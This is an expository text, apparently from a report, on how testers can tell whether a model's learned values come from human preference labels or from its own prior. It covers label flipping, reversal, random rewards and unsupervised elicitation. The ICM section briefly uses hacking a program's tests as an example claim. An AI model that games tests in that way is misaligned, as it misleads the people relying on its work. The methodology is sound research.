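This would make the assumptions depend on human data, and a tester could check that they do by changing the judgements. The developer would still have to assume that shared judgements are the right standard, and decide whose judgements to use when they conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

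### Refitting the same behaviour under several models

A tester cannot remove normative assumptions but can find out which conclusions depend on them. To do this, the tester fits the same behaviour under several plausible planners and reports which inferred values stay the same.

Suppose the woman sets her alarm on 73% of evenings and goes back to sleep on 73% of the mornings when it rings. On mornings when her dog barks to go out, she gets up 95% of the time, and the barking stops at once. The table shows four planners that reproduce these figures, all with β = 1. In the last column she has no present bias but wrongly expects in the evening that she will wake up rested.

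| Inferred difference in value | Noisily rational | Halves later rewards | Quarters later rewards | Misjudges her tiredness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run minus extra sleep | −1 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| Dog minus extra sleep | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dog minus run | 4 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Setting the alarm for its own sake | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the dog's advantage over extra sleep is the same in all four columns. Whether we infer that she would rather run or sleep depends entirely on which planner we assume. If we assume she is noisily rational, we can explain the alarm only by supposing that she enjoys setting it.

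Changing β would only rescale the numbers in the table, as it did for the driver's choice of lane. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, report more generally that a wrong β never changes how the inferred reward ranks policies. But they prove that any error, however small, in the discount factor or in the model of how actions lead to outcomes removes the guarantee of a roughly correct reward.

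A small error in the discount factor can matter because behaviour leaves potential shaping undetermined. Shaping that cancels out at a discount factor of 0.90 doesn't quite cancel at 0.91, and the remainder can outweigh the real reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also find that tiny errors in the planner can cause huge errors in the reward, but only in cases constructed for the purpose. They prove that if the data identifies the reward and choices respond to it regularly enough, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most proportional to the error in the planner. They tested this on a game in which ten people tried to land a spacecraft and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the assumed planner came closer to how the people actually played, the error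 in the inferred reward shrank.

The two papers are compatible because the landing game left only the landing pad's position unknown in the reward, whereas Skalse and Abate's results on the discount factor allow every possible reward. Narrowing the set of rewards makes inference more stable, but it also imposes a strong prior. A tester should therefore vary the set of candidate rewards along with the discount factor, the person's beliefs and the type of bias.

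Predictive accuracy can exclude planners that fit the behaviour badly, but Shah and colleagues' results show that it is a poor way to choose among those that fit well. The list of planners is also a normative assumption. If it included the negated version of each planner, every nonzero value in the table would appear with both signs, and none would pass the test. A report of the test should therefore name the planners used. Given this table, a developer could reasonably build an assistant that wakes the woman for her dog, but should ask her before building one that wakes her for a run.

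## Changing the human data and measuring the response

The next step, unlike the checks so far, requires training a model. The tester changes the labels, retrains, and compares the result with what a learner guided only by labels would do.

The simplest change is to flip some labels at random, so that the response a person rejected counts as the one they preferred. This change also reveals the least about where the AI's values come from.

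### What random flips should do

Suppose a share p of people prefer response A to response B, and the tester flips each label with probability ε. A label then favours A if the person chose A and the tester left it alone, or if the person chose B and the tester flipped it:

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use the same model of noise. A learner that fits Bradley-Terry scores to plenty of labels, and has no leanings of its own, will set the gap between A and B to the log-odds of this new probability. If 80% of people prefer A, the formula gives:

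| Labels flipped | Share of labels favouring A | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 100% | 20% | −1.39 |

Flipping 30% of the labels shrinks the score gap between the two responses by almost two-thirds, but response A still scores higher. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so a learner that relies only on the labels would be exactly as accurate as before. Stable accuracy under moderate noise is therefore not evidence that the learner's priors dominate.

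The size of the gap is more informative. For this pair, the gap halves when the tester flips 22% of the labels. It would halve at 15% if 95% of people preferred A, and at just under 25% if people were almost evenly split. Halving the gap never takes more than 25%, because flipping that many labels moves the share favouring A halfway to 50%, which reduces the log-odds by at least half.

Real datasets are finite, so noise also lowers accuracy somewhat. If 25 people compare A and B, the chance that most of the labels favour B is below 0.1% with clean labels and about 11% with 30% of them flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They prove that, for a version corrected for noise, the error is at most proportional to 1/((1 − 2ε)√n), where ε is the fraction of labels flipped and n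 is the number of comparisons. To keep the same guarantee with 30% of the labels flipped, a developer needs 6.25 times as many comparisons as with clean labels. A drop in accuracy can therefore result from the size of the dataset as much as from the learner itself.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models based on four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, 15 of the 16 combinations of dataset and model kept between 85% and 95% of their original accuracy. The other kept 79%, so if its clean accuracy was 70%, it would have dropped to about 55%, close to guessing. The predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as the formula implies. Shen and colleagues conclude that noise makes reward models less certain but does not reverse their predictions.

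Learners were less resilient in other experiments. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the accuracy of DPO and a related method, SimPO, fell sharply as the flip rate rose. The chance of a flip depended on the pair of responses, including their length. If the flip rate for some kind of pair exceeds 50%, most labels for those pairs favor the wrong response, and a learner that follows its labels will learn the reversed preference.

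### A reward model under rising noise

Besides testing raters for choice blindness, Wu trained reward models on the same Anthropic dataset, HH-RLHF, after flipping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels. The training set had 160,800 pairs, and the test set had 8,552 pairs with unchanged labels. One reward model used DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and the other used Gemma 2, with 2 billion. Wu repeated each DeBERTa condition with five random seeds and each Gemma condition with three.

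DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%, then by 17.4 points at 50%, where it reached chance. The abstract's description of accuracy as "virtually unchanged" is fair only for the lower rates. Even at 10%, the corrupted model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the clean one, but accuracy changed little because the newly wrong rankings mostly cancelled out the newly right ones. Some of those differences would probably appear between any two training runs.

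The reward margin, the average gap between preferred and rejected responses, fell much sooner. In Wu's fitted curves, it halved at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Annotators often disagree about this dataset, so most pairs are probably close to even. If so, the formula predicts that a purely label-driven learner's margin would halve just under 25%, later than DeBERTa's did and earlier than Gemma's. Since the data and flip rates were the same for both models, the difference must come from the learners, including their training settings, or from fitting a curve to only five flip rates. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise.

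Which labels were flipped also mattered. Wu flipped either the 30% of pairs with the largest margins or the 30% with the smallest. Flipping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping the large-margin pairs left it largely intact. For DeBERTa, flipping the small-margin pairs changed 40% of test rankings, compared with 23% for the large-margin pairs. This is a little surprising, because the Bradley-Terry loss has its largest gradient when a label contradicts a confident prediction. It is also worrying, because Wu expects human labels to be least reliable on small-margin pairs. A tester who flips labels uniformly may therefore underestimate how much ordinary human error affects a learned value.

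### Training on pure noise

At a flip rate of 50%, each response in a pair gets half the labels, whatever people prefer, so any consistent order in the resulting scores must come from the learner. Wu reports that a reward model trained this way clearly tended to score longer responses higher. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.39, so length accounted for only about 15% of the variation in ranks.

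This result shows which way the prior leans but gives little evidence of how strongly. When the labels cancel out, the scores are all close together, so a tiny influence can decide their order. The same influence might hardly matter in a model trained on clean labels. To measure its strength, a tester could calculate how many points of reward an extra hundred words adds in each model. Wu's paper compares the 0.39 with a correlation of 0.16 for the clean model, but the 0.39 is a rank correlation and the 0.16 is an ordinary one. The ordinary correlation with length rose to 0.29 at 30% flips and then fell to 0.15 at 50%.

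Training a reward model on random labels can separate the learner's own length bias from the bias it picks up from human data. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured the traits that human feedback encourages and found that people favoured more verbose responses in all three datasets it compared. A reward model trained on clean labels may therefore have learned to reward length from people, but one trained on random labels cannot have. If both models reward length, a developer who relabels the data to favour brevity will also have to overcome the learner's own bias.

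*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) goes from clean to fully random labels with a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Its labels run from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better), and the experiment replaced some of them with random draws from that scale. A random label points the right way about half the time, ignoring ties, so replacing 50% of the labels is roughly like flipping 25%:

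| Labels replaced | Roughly equivalent flips | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% |

The paper concludes that a model trained on fully random labels learns essentially nothing, which is right on average. But the model ranked 66.8% of the benchmark's reasoning pairs correctly, and only 39.8% of the safety pairs on a second benchmark. For a test of the prior, a score well below 50% is as interesting as one well above it, because both suggest a consistent ordering that did not come from the labels. These figures describe a single condition, though, and another seed might reverse them. A leaning that comes from the base model should recur across seeds.

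In the same experiment, moving every label one step up or down the scale left accuracy at 84.6%. A one-step move can weaken a preference or turn it into a tie but never reverses one, so this result doesn't show that the reward model ignored its labels.

Random feedback can have much larger effects in reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts that a Qwen model specialised in mathematics gained 21.4 points on a test after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about why. Training may have amplified the Qwen model's existing habit of reasoning in code, the model may have seen the test during pretraining, or stronger models may lose less from bad feedback. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the learner's effect better by training two checkpoints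 of OLMo 2 on the same responses and the same random rewards. One checkpoint still gained more than the other. Without the random-reward run on Qwen, a developer would have credited all 29.1 points to the correct rewards. These experiments concern mathematical ability, not values, but a developer could make the same mistake about values.

### Reversing every label

Reversing every label is a stronger test than flipping labels at random. Random flips should shrink the gap for a label-driven learner, but many other things can also shrink it. Full reversal should make that learner prefer everything it used to reject. It also requires no extra data, because the reversed labels are exactly as consistent as the originals.

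If the learner's own leaning and the effect of the labels simply add up, which isn't guaranteed in a neural network, reversal separates them:

effect of the labels = (original gap − reversed gap) / 2

learner's leaning = (original gap + reversed gap) / 2

For example, suppose a reward model scores a frank answer 1.6 points above a flattering one after normal training, and 0.8 points below it after training on reversed labels. The labels then contribute 1.2 points and the learner's prior contributes 0.4. If the prior dominated, the gap would stay near 1.6 in both runs.

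Raters also reward correct facts and readable sentences, so reversing a whole dataset trains the model to prefer errors and unreadable prose. The resulting model may be too broken for researchers to learn much about its values. It is better to reverse only the comparisons that bear on the value being studied, or to write pairs of responses that differ in little else.

In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues had a Qwen model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts on 11 contested topics, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then trained language models with the supporting response marked as preferred, and separately with the opposing response preferred.

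To measure the effect, the researchers asked each model 550 questions, 50 per topic, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and they averaged these probabilities. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. Drift is the change in one of these averages over a stage of training.

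The next table combines their results for a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. The model's score is its average probability of support minus its average probability of opposition, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Each entry is the score after training on the supporting labels minus the score after training on the reversed ones, so the largest possible value is 2. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF.

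| Topic | PPO | SimPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.01 | 0.51 | 1.77 |
| Climate change action | 0.14 | 0.38 | 1.43 |
| Death penalty | 0.18 | 0.06 | 1.20 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.26 | 1.07 |
| Racism | 0.09 | 0.19 | −0.09 |

With DPO, the labels had a very large effect on four of these five topics. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens a stance the model already leans towards but only partly moves it towards one it leans against. Their immigration results fit this, since support rose by 0.53 with the supporting labels and opposition rose by 0.46 with the reversed ones. But on abortion, the reversed labels raised opposition by 0.90, so opposition must have become the model's dominant stance. Clear labels can therefore sometimes override a model's starting values.

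A tester who had used only PPO would have reached the opposite conclusion from the same starting model and preference pairs. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and found that a weaker penalty allowed larger drifts. SimPO has no such penalty, but its training signal fades once the preferred response is ahead by a set margin. The DPO runs also used a learning rate 20 times higher than the other two, which could explain part of the difference. All of these possible causes are part of the learner, so a reversal test measures data dependence for one training recipe at a time.

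### Swapping in data with different values

Many models learn much of their behaviour before they are trained on labels, through supervised fine-tuning, in which they imitate example answers. These answers have no labels to reverse, but a tester can replace the whole collection with one that expresses different values.

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned each of four purely pretrained models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion) on WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and a chatbot, and separately on Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks and answers. Neither dataset was built to teach values, but among the examples related to the study's 11 topics, the team classified 72.3% of WildChat's as neutral and 67% of Alpaca's as supportive.

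The models took on these profiles. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer by 0.38, and most of the increase came in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. Both runs started from the same base model, so the difference is due to the data.

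Whether people caused the difference is less clear. In WildChat, people wrote the questions but an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, wrote the answers. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% gave a balanced discussion. Much of the neutrality that the new models learned therefore came from another AI's refusals. Alpaca's answers also came from a language model. High data dependence here means that the values depend on the fine-tuning data, but a tester still has to trace who or what produced that data.

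Replacement also changes more than reversal does. WildChat has over five times as many training examples as Alpaca and covers different subjects in a different style. Any of these differences could affect the trained model's answers. A cleaner experiment would keep the training questions and change only the stance of their answers.

In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team cautions against assuming the same of other models. A tester who changes only the preference labels may therefore be changing the wrong data.

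### When the value does not move

Bhatia and colleagues also continued training their fine-tuned models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and report little or no change in values. On UltraFeedback, for instance, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.02 and for climate action by 0.01. Some changes were larger, up to 0.27 for SimPO on climate action, but most were small compared with the effect of fine-tuning.

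Bhatia and colleagues suspected that this result came from the data rather than from a prior too strong for human preferences to change. They estimated the stance of the preferred and rejected responses in each pair and found that the difference, which they call the value gap, was very small in most pairs. The responses differed mainly in style, such as length and tone.

A simple reward shows why this matters. Let a response's score be

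r = w × stance + u × length

and suppose A and B take the same stance. Then

r(A) − r(B) = u × (length of A − length of B)

The weight w cancels out of this difference, and the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference, so no set of labels for such a pair can teach the learner anything about w. Flipping, randomising or reversing the labels will change u but leave w at its initial value. The value would look completely insensitive to human data, although the learner had received no data about it.

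DPO training on the synthetic pairs, which had a large value gap, produced large drifts in the same Llama model. The small drifts on standard data therefore do not show that the model's prior was too strong to change. The synthetic pairs served as a positive control, a run in which a responsive learner should change. Without such a control, a null result is weak evidence of a strong prior.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to look for such gaps without choosing the values in advance. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal representation of text into features people can interpret. The method distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from the preferences annotators express in it. If the two responses annotators compare never differ in candour, for example, the dataset can't measure a preference for candour, however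 strongly annotators hold it.

Even a failed positive control can have several explanations. PPO barely changed the Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat, despite the large value gap, and the penalty is a likely cause. In runs that started from Alpaca, PPO lowered support for immigration by 0.35 when the labels favoured opposition. That would suggest that the starting model matters too, but the paper reports identical drift sizes for Llama and Qwen in this setting, so at least one set is probably wrong.

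The result for racism is harder to interpret. With DPO, reversing the labels changed the balance between support and opposition by only 0.09, in the wrong direction. The base model may have a strong prior that the labels could not shift. But the classifier judged whether each answer "supports" the topic of racism, and it may have counted support for action against racism as support for the topic. When the labels favoured opposition, the probabilities of support and opposition both rose, by 0.18 and 0.15, which makes a measurement problem plausible. The result can't support a conclusion about the prior until someone has read a sample of the answers.

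Removing data is even less conclusive than relabelling it. The Google DeepMind team reports that filtering out fine-tuning examples that show an unwanted trait, such as expressing negative emotion or being confused about the date, often works surprisingly poorly, and discusses seven hypotheses about why. A trait that survives filtering could come from pretraining, but the remaining examples could also teach it indirectly. Adding examples of the opposite behaviour would be a stronger test, because a learner that responds to the data should then move past neutral towards the opposite behaviour.

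### Errors that spoil these tests

The most common way to miss an effect is to measure only accuracy. Wu shows what this can miss by testing how reward models choose between responses. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 responses, a corrupted reward model picked the one it scored highest from up to 64 of them, and the clean reward model scored the choice. Picking with the clean model raised this score by 0.335 over a random choice. With 50% of labels flipped, the gain was zero. Yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more responses, so a developer who tracked only those scores would have seen steady improvement. Studies should report the margin, the number of changed rankings and the quality of the chosen responses alongside accuracy.

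Relying on one random seed can also make ordinary variation look like an effect. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports 61.9% accuracy on reasoning with half the labels replaced and 72.4% with three-quarters replaced. More noise should not make a reward model better, so a ten-point difference in a single category may be due to chance. Small effects are easy to miss with one seed. When Wu compared one clean DeBERTa model with one trained on 10% flipped labels, a standard statistical test detected the corruption in 64% of the comparisons. A test that used all five seeds detected it clearly.

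The last error is using test questions too close to the training data. Shen and colleagues found that adding more preference data improved accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but often didn't improve scores on RewardBench and sometimes lowered them. Held-out pairs share the training set's prompts, writing style and annotators' habits, so a learner can do well on them without learning anything that applies elsewhere. Test questions can also overlap with the pretraining data. The Qwen model that gained so much from random rewards could reconstruct 54.6% of the test's problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, and its gains largely vanished on a newer test.

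Bhatia and colleagues' synthetic pairs covered the same 11 topics as their test questions. Their results therefore show that DPO can change a model's answers about immigration when the training data covers immigration, but not how far the change spreads. A tester could measure that by adding questions on subjects the training pairs never mention, such as whether a town should translate its official forms, and comparing the answers of models trained on the original and reversed labels.

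## Training without human labels as a comparison

Reversing the labels shows whether they can change a value, but not whether the model needed them to acquire it. A no-label control tests this by training a second copy of the same base model without any human labels. If both models end up with the same value, the labels were not needed to produce it.

Random labels, like those in *Aligning to Illusions*, are the simplest control, but they push all the scores close together, so they show little about what the base model can do unaided. A more demanding control is to train on the best labels the base model can produce. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced a method for producing such labels, called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). Alizadeh and colleagues used it to produce the moral labels described earlier.

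### How a model labels its own data

The method needs a purely pretrained model and a set of unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". It searches for true-or-false labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can easily predict from one another.

To measure predictability, Wen and colleagues hide one label, show the model the other labelled claims, and record the probability it gives to the hidden label. They repeat this for every claim and add up the logarithms:

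P(D) = sum of log p(label of claim i | claim i and all the other labelled claims)

A high total suggests that the labels all follow a single concept the model already has. But labelling everything "true" can also score well, so a second term, I(D), counts contradictions. For comparisons, the only rule is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. The score for a set of labels D is

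U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

where α is the weight on predictability and starts at 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. The probabilities below are invented to show how the score works. I(D) counts each contradictory pair twice.

| Labels for the four claims | Probability of each label given the rest | α × P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
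|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.50 | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The second row reverses every label in the first and is just as consistent. It scores lower only because the model already associates the word "harmless" with honesty and correct code. Which labeling scores higher therefore depends on pretraining and on people's choice of the word "harmless".

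The last row has the highest score even though it contradicts itself. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone still left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly:

1. Label a few claims at random. Eight usually works well.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent combination of labels for the two claims and choose the one with the highest score.
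4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score by d, keep it anyway with probability exp(−d/T).

T starts at 10 and falls during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and a 2% chance at the thousandth. The search can return to claims it has already labelled, so it can recover from a bad start. In one test, starting with only wrong labels moderately reduced the final accuracy. After the search ends, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels it produced.

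### Human labels against the model's own

Wen and colleagues tried this on Alpaca, a dataset in which people compare pairs of assistant responses. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,048 pairs and tested it on 933. The model agreed with people on 68.0% of the test pairs after training on its own labels and 65.5% after training on human labels, so it did not need human labels to reach this level of agreement.

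The human training labels were also fairly poor. Each came from one person, while each test label was the majority vote of four. On two tasks with more reliable labels, ICM scored about a point lower than training on those labels did, with 90.9% against 92.0% for spotting common misconceptions and 77.0% against 78.1% for checking mathematical solutions.

Wen and colleagues also made labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had random errors, and models prompted with these labels did substantially worse. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's existing understanding of the task better. If so, ICM succeeds partly because it never requires the model to learn anything foreign to it.

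Two models with equal accuracy can also have different values. If each agrees with people on 68% of pairs, they could agree with each other on as few as 36%, if they make their mistakes on different pairs. A tester should therefore compare the two models' choices on each pair as well as their overall accuracy.

In the largest experiment, researchers trained two versions of an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, each through 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning guided by a different reward model. One reward model learned from 5,000 pairs of responses that the pretrained Sonnet model had labelled using a variant of ICM for long texts. The other learned from the high-quality human labels that Anthropic uses in production. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

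Another reward model, the production one for Claude 4 Opus, judged this comparison. If some of its preferences came from similar pretraining, it would tend to score highly whatever the pretrained Sonnet model already favoured. Human judges might have noticed differences that it missed.

People also supplied the task description, "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". Those three adjectives specified which of the model's many concepts to apply, so the experiment removed the labels but kept an instruction about values. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a post about the work, says the method still needs human input such as a task description or a constitution, because it gives only limited control over the model's behavior.

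In a direct test of the reward models, the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human-labelled pairs was also more accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 pairs without human labels. It reached 66% on two difficult test sets where most reward models were close to guessing. But a version trained on only 512 human labels did worse than the ICM version trained on 5,000 unlabelled pairs. Whether human labels look redundant therefore depends partly on how many are used.

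### A preference that only labels can teach

Suppose a group of people likes poems about the sun. Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, kept only pairs in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun", and marked that poem as the preferred one. They then asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama model which poem was better, using a prompt that didn't mention the sun. ICM did no better than guessing.

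The researchers designed this task to be impossible, but the algorithm fails for a reason that applies to every no-label control. Without labels, it gives the same answers whether people love poems about the sun or hate them. On any comparison task, its accuracy for one group and its accuracy for a group with exactly opposite preferences must therefore add up to 100%, so it beats chance only when the prior already favors the group's preferences. The model that agreed with Alpaca's annotators 68% of the time would have agreed with annotators who had the opposite preferences 32% of the time.

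With labels, a learner could quickly identify the group's favourite word. If it started with 1,000 possible words, and each wrong word pointed to the preferred poem half the time, about one wrong word would still fit by luck after ten labelled pairs. After 20, the chance that any wrong word still fits would be about one in 1,000. No number of unlabelled poems could identify the word, because they contain no information about which poems this group likes.

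Humans can also supply this information without labels. If the task description had said that the better poem is the one about the sun, the model could presumably have labelled the pairs correctly, because that one sentence states the whole preference. The experiment therefore distinguishes between values learned in pretraining that a word like "better" can elicit and values that somebody has to state or demonstrate.

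Many real values are as specific to one group as a taste for sun poems, though few are as arbitrary. For example, a hospital's patients may have a view about how bluntly an assistant should discuss a prognosis. Pretraining text contains many opinions on the subject, but not these patients' answer. A model trained without their input might still guess it correctly, but the tester would have to ask the patients to find out.

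A tester can also use sun poems as a positive control, because a model trained on the labels should learn this preference if it can learn new values at all.

### Moral judgements without moral labels

Everyday morality is at the other extreme, because people write about it constantly. Alizadeh and colleagues tested ICM on both the Commonsense Norm Bank and ETHICS, a dataset that sorts moral questions by ethical framework. On ETHICS, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on everyday right and wrong, and from about 58% to 80% on questions of duty and justice. It rose only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant. The 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 82% on the utilitarian questions.

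The same model needs human labels much more for some moral judgements than for others, so a tester should run the control separately for each value. On ETHICS, fine-tuning on human labels also did better than ICM's raw labels, but fine-tuning on ICM's labels closed the gap on most of the tasks.

The team then trained reward models on about 199,000 Norm Bank examples. ICM labelled 4,000 of them. The team trained a first reward model on these, used it to label the rest, and trained a final reward model on the full set. The final model agreed with human moral judgements 71.3% to 75.4% of the time, which the researchers describe as close to the result for a reward model trained on human labels.

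Another test measured equal treatment by combining 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, such as immigrants, deaf people and Mormons, and counting how often a model denied a group its rights. The pretrained models erred in 12.0% of cases, their chatbot versions in 9.9%, and ICM in 4.1%. Improvements were smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

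Part of this improvement may come from the algorithm's inductive bias. The right answer to "these people have the right to own property" is the same for all 213 groups, and mutual predictability favors giving similar claims the same label. ICM would therefore tend to treat groups alike even if the model had no commitment to equality. The same tendency could produce mistakes on questions where groups should be treated differently, such as who needs a wheelchair ramp.

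### When the model finds a different concept

The coherent concept that ICM finds may not be the one the tester had in mind. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested for this danger in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using several methods that need no labels for the task in question. They replaced ICM, which takes a lot of compute, with a related method that takes less. This method starts with a set of labels, has the model relabel the examples using those labels as a guide, and repeats this several times. Earlier work had found it about as accurate as ICM.

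One dataset consisted of political statements, each labelled for accuracy and political leaning. The methods found leaning when the prompt asked about it, but all but one type of method still produced labels that matched leaning more closely when the prompt asked about accuracy. In a second dataset, of online comments, most methods tracked toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness. Only the relabelling method avoided this, but it failed on the political statements.

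Flattery caused similar trouble. The researchers took pairs of mathematical solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a note that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing the verb tense lowered it by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is a more prominent feature to the model than punctuation or tense.

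The researchers also mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions that have no agreed right answer, hoping the methods would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics. The methods were often at least as confident about the politics. According to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), their own summary, the relabelling method marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

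This last result is worrying, but it is also informative for a tester. If an assistant trained on human labels leans liberal and a no-label control built on the same base model does too, the raters' politics are not needed to explain the leaning. The other results suggest that the base model may still hold a value that does not appear in the control, because a more prominent concept may have taken its place.

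### Redundant labels can still change a value

A match between the models trained with and without human labels shows that the labels were unnecessary for that base model, set of examples and task description. Different labels might still change the learned value, so the tester also has to train on reversed labels to find out whether they do or the prior dominates.

Whether labels can change a value matters most when people change their minds. A developer could stop collecting labels for now and start again when opinion shifts, but new labels would achieve little if the prior dominates. In Bhatia and colleagues' abortion experiment, reversed labels did override the model's initial stance.

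A mismatch is ambiguous too. Human labels may have taught the model a value it lacked, or a habit of the raters such as picking the longer answer. The control may also have failed to bring out something already present in the model.

### A reward model that disagreed with its labels

An older experiment came close to this comparison with a much smaller model. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of a 435-million-parameter reward model. The earlier version was trained on three datasets about answering questions, summarising and following instructions. The later one was also trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo listed the traits of each response, and the researchers estimated how much each trait raised or lowered the reward.

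Harmlessness lowered a response's score by 0.85 points in the earlier version of the reward model and raised it by 2.09 points in the later one. The earlier version had learned from other feedback, so it is not a true no-label control, but the comparison shows that this reward model needed something like HH-RLHF to learn to reward harmlessness.

Even so, the later version preferred the response that people had rejected in 26% of the dataset's pairs. Revel and colleagues also worked out which response GPT-4 Turbo favoured:

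| Reward model before and after HH-RLHF | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with people both times | 48% | 86% |
| Disagreed, then agreed | 26% | 74% |
| Disagreed both times | 18% | 34% |
| Agreed, then disagreed | 8% | 47% |

When the reward model disagreed with the human label, GPT-4 Turbo usually did too, if it had a preference. It rated the responses as tied in 73% of pairs, and the last column appears to exclude these ties. If ties were equally common in every row, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the reward model over the human label in only about one in six of the disputed pairs.

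One explanation is that the human labels are noisy. The many ties support this, and when Revel and colleagues read some of the pairs, they often couldn't tell the responses apart either. The other is that both models inherited a judgement from pretraining that the raters did not share. The researchers suspect that the two models represent helpfulness and harmlessness in similar ways, but they couldn't test this without access to the pretraining data.

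Noise alone could produce this pattern. Suppose raters chose the worse response in 20% of pairs, and each model independently finds the better one 90% of the time. The reward model would then disagree with people on 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo would agree with people on 35% of those disputed pairs and 88% of the others. The averages from the table are 38% and 82%.

Noise is therefore probably the main cause, especially since people often disagree about this dataset. But a shared leaning among the models would produce much the same table. To separate them, a tester could show the disputed pairs to several new people. If most of them agree with the models, the original labels were mistakes, but if most agree with the original raters, the models share a leaning that people don't.

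### Random rewards in mathematics

Random rewards offer a parallel from mathematics, where answers are easier to check. In the experiment described earlier, random rewards gave Qwen most of the improvement that correct rewards did, but Llama and OLMo 2 gained little or got worse. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes Qwen's improvement to clipping, a rule that limits how much one training step can raise the probability of a word. With a limit of 20%, a word's probability can rise from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. Habits that are already strong can therefore gain the most, even when rewards are random.

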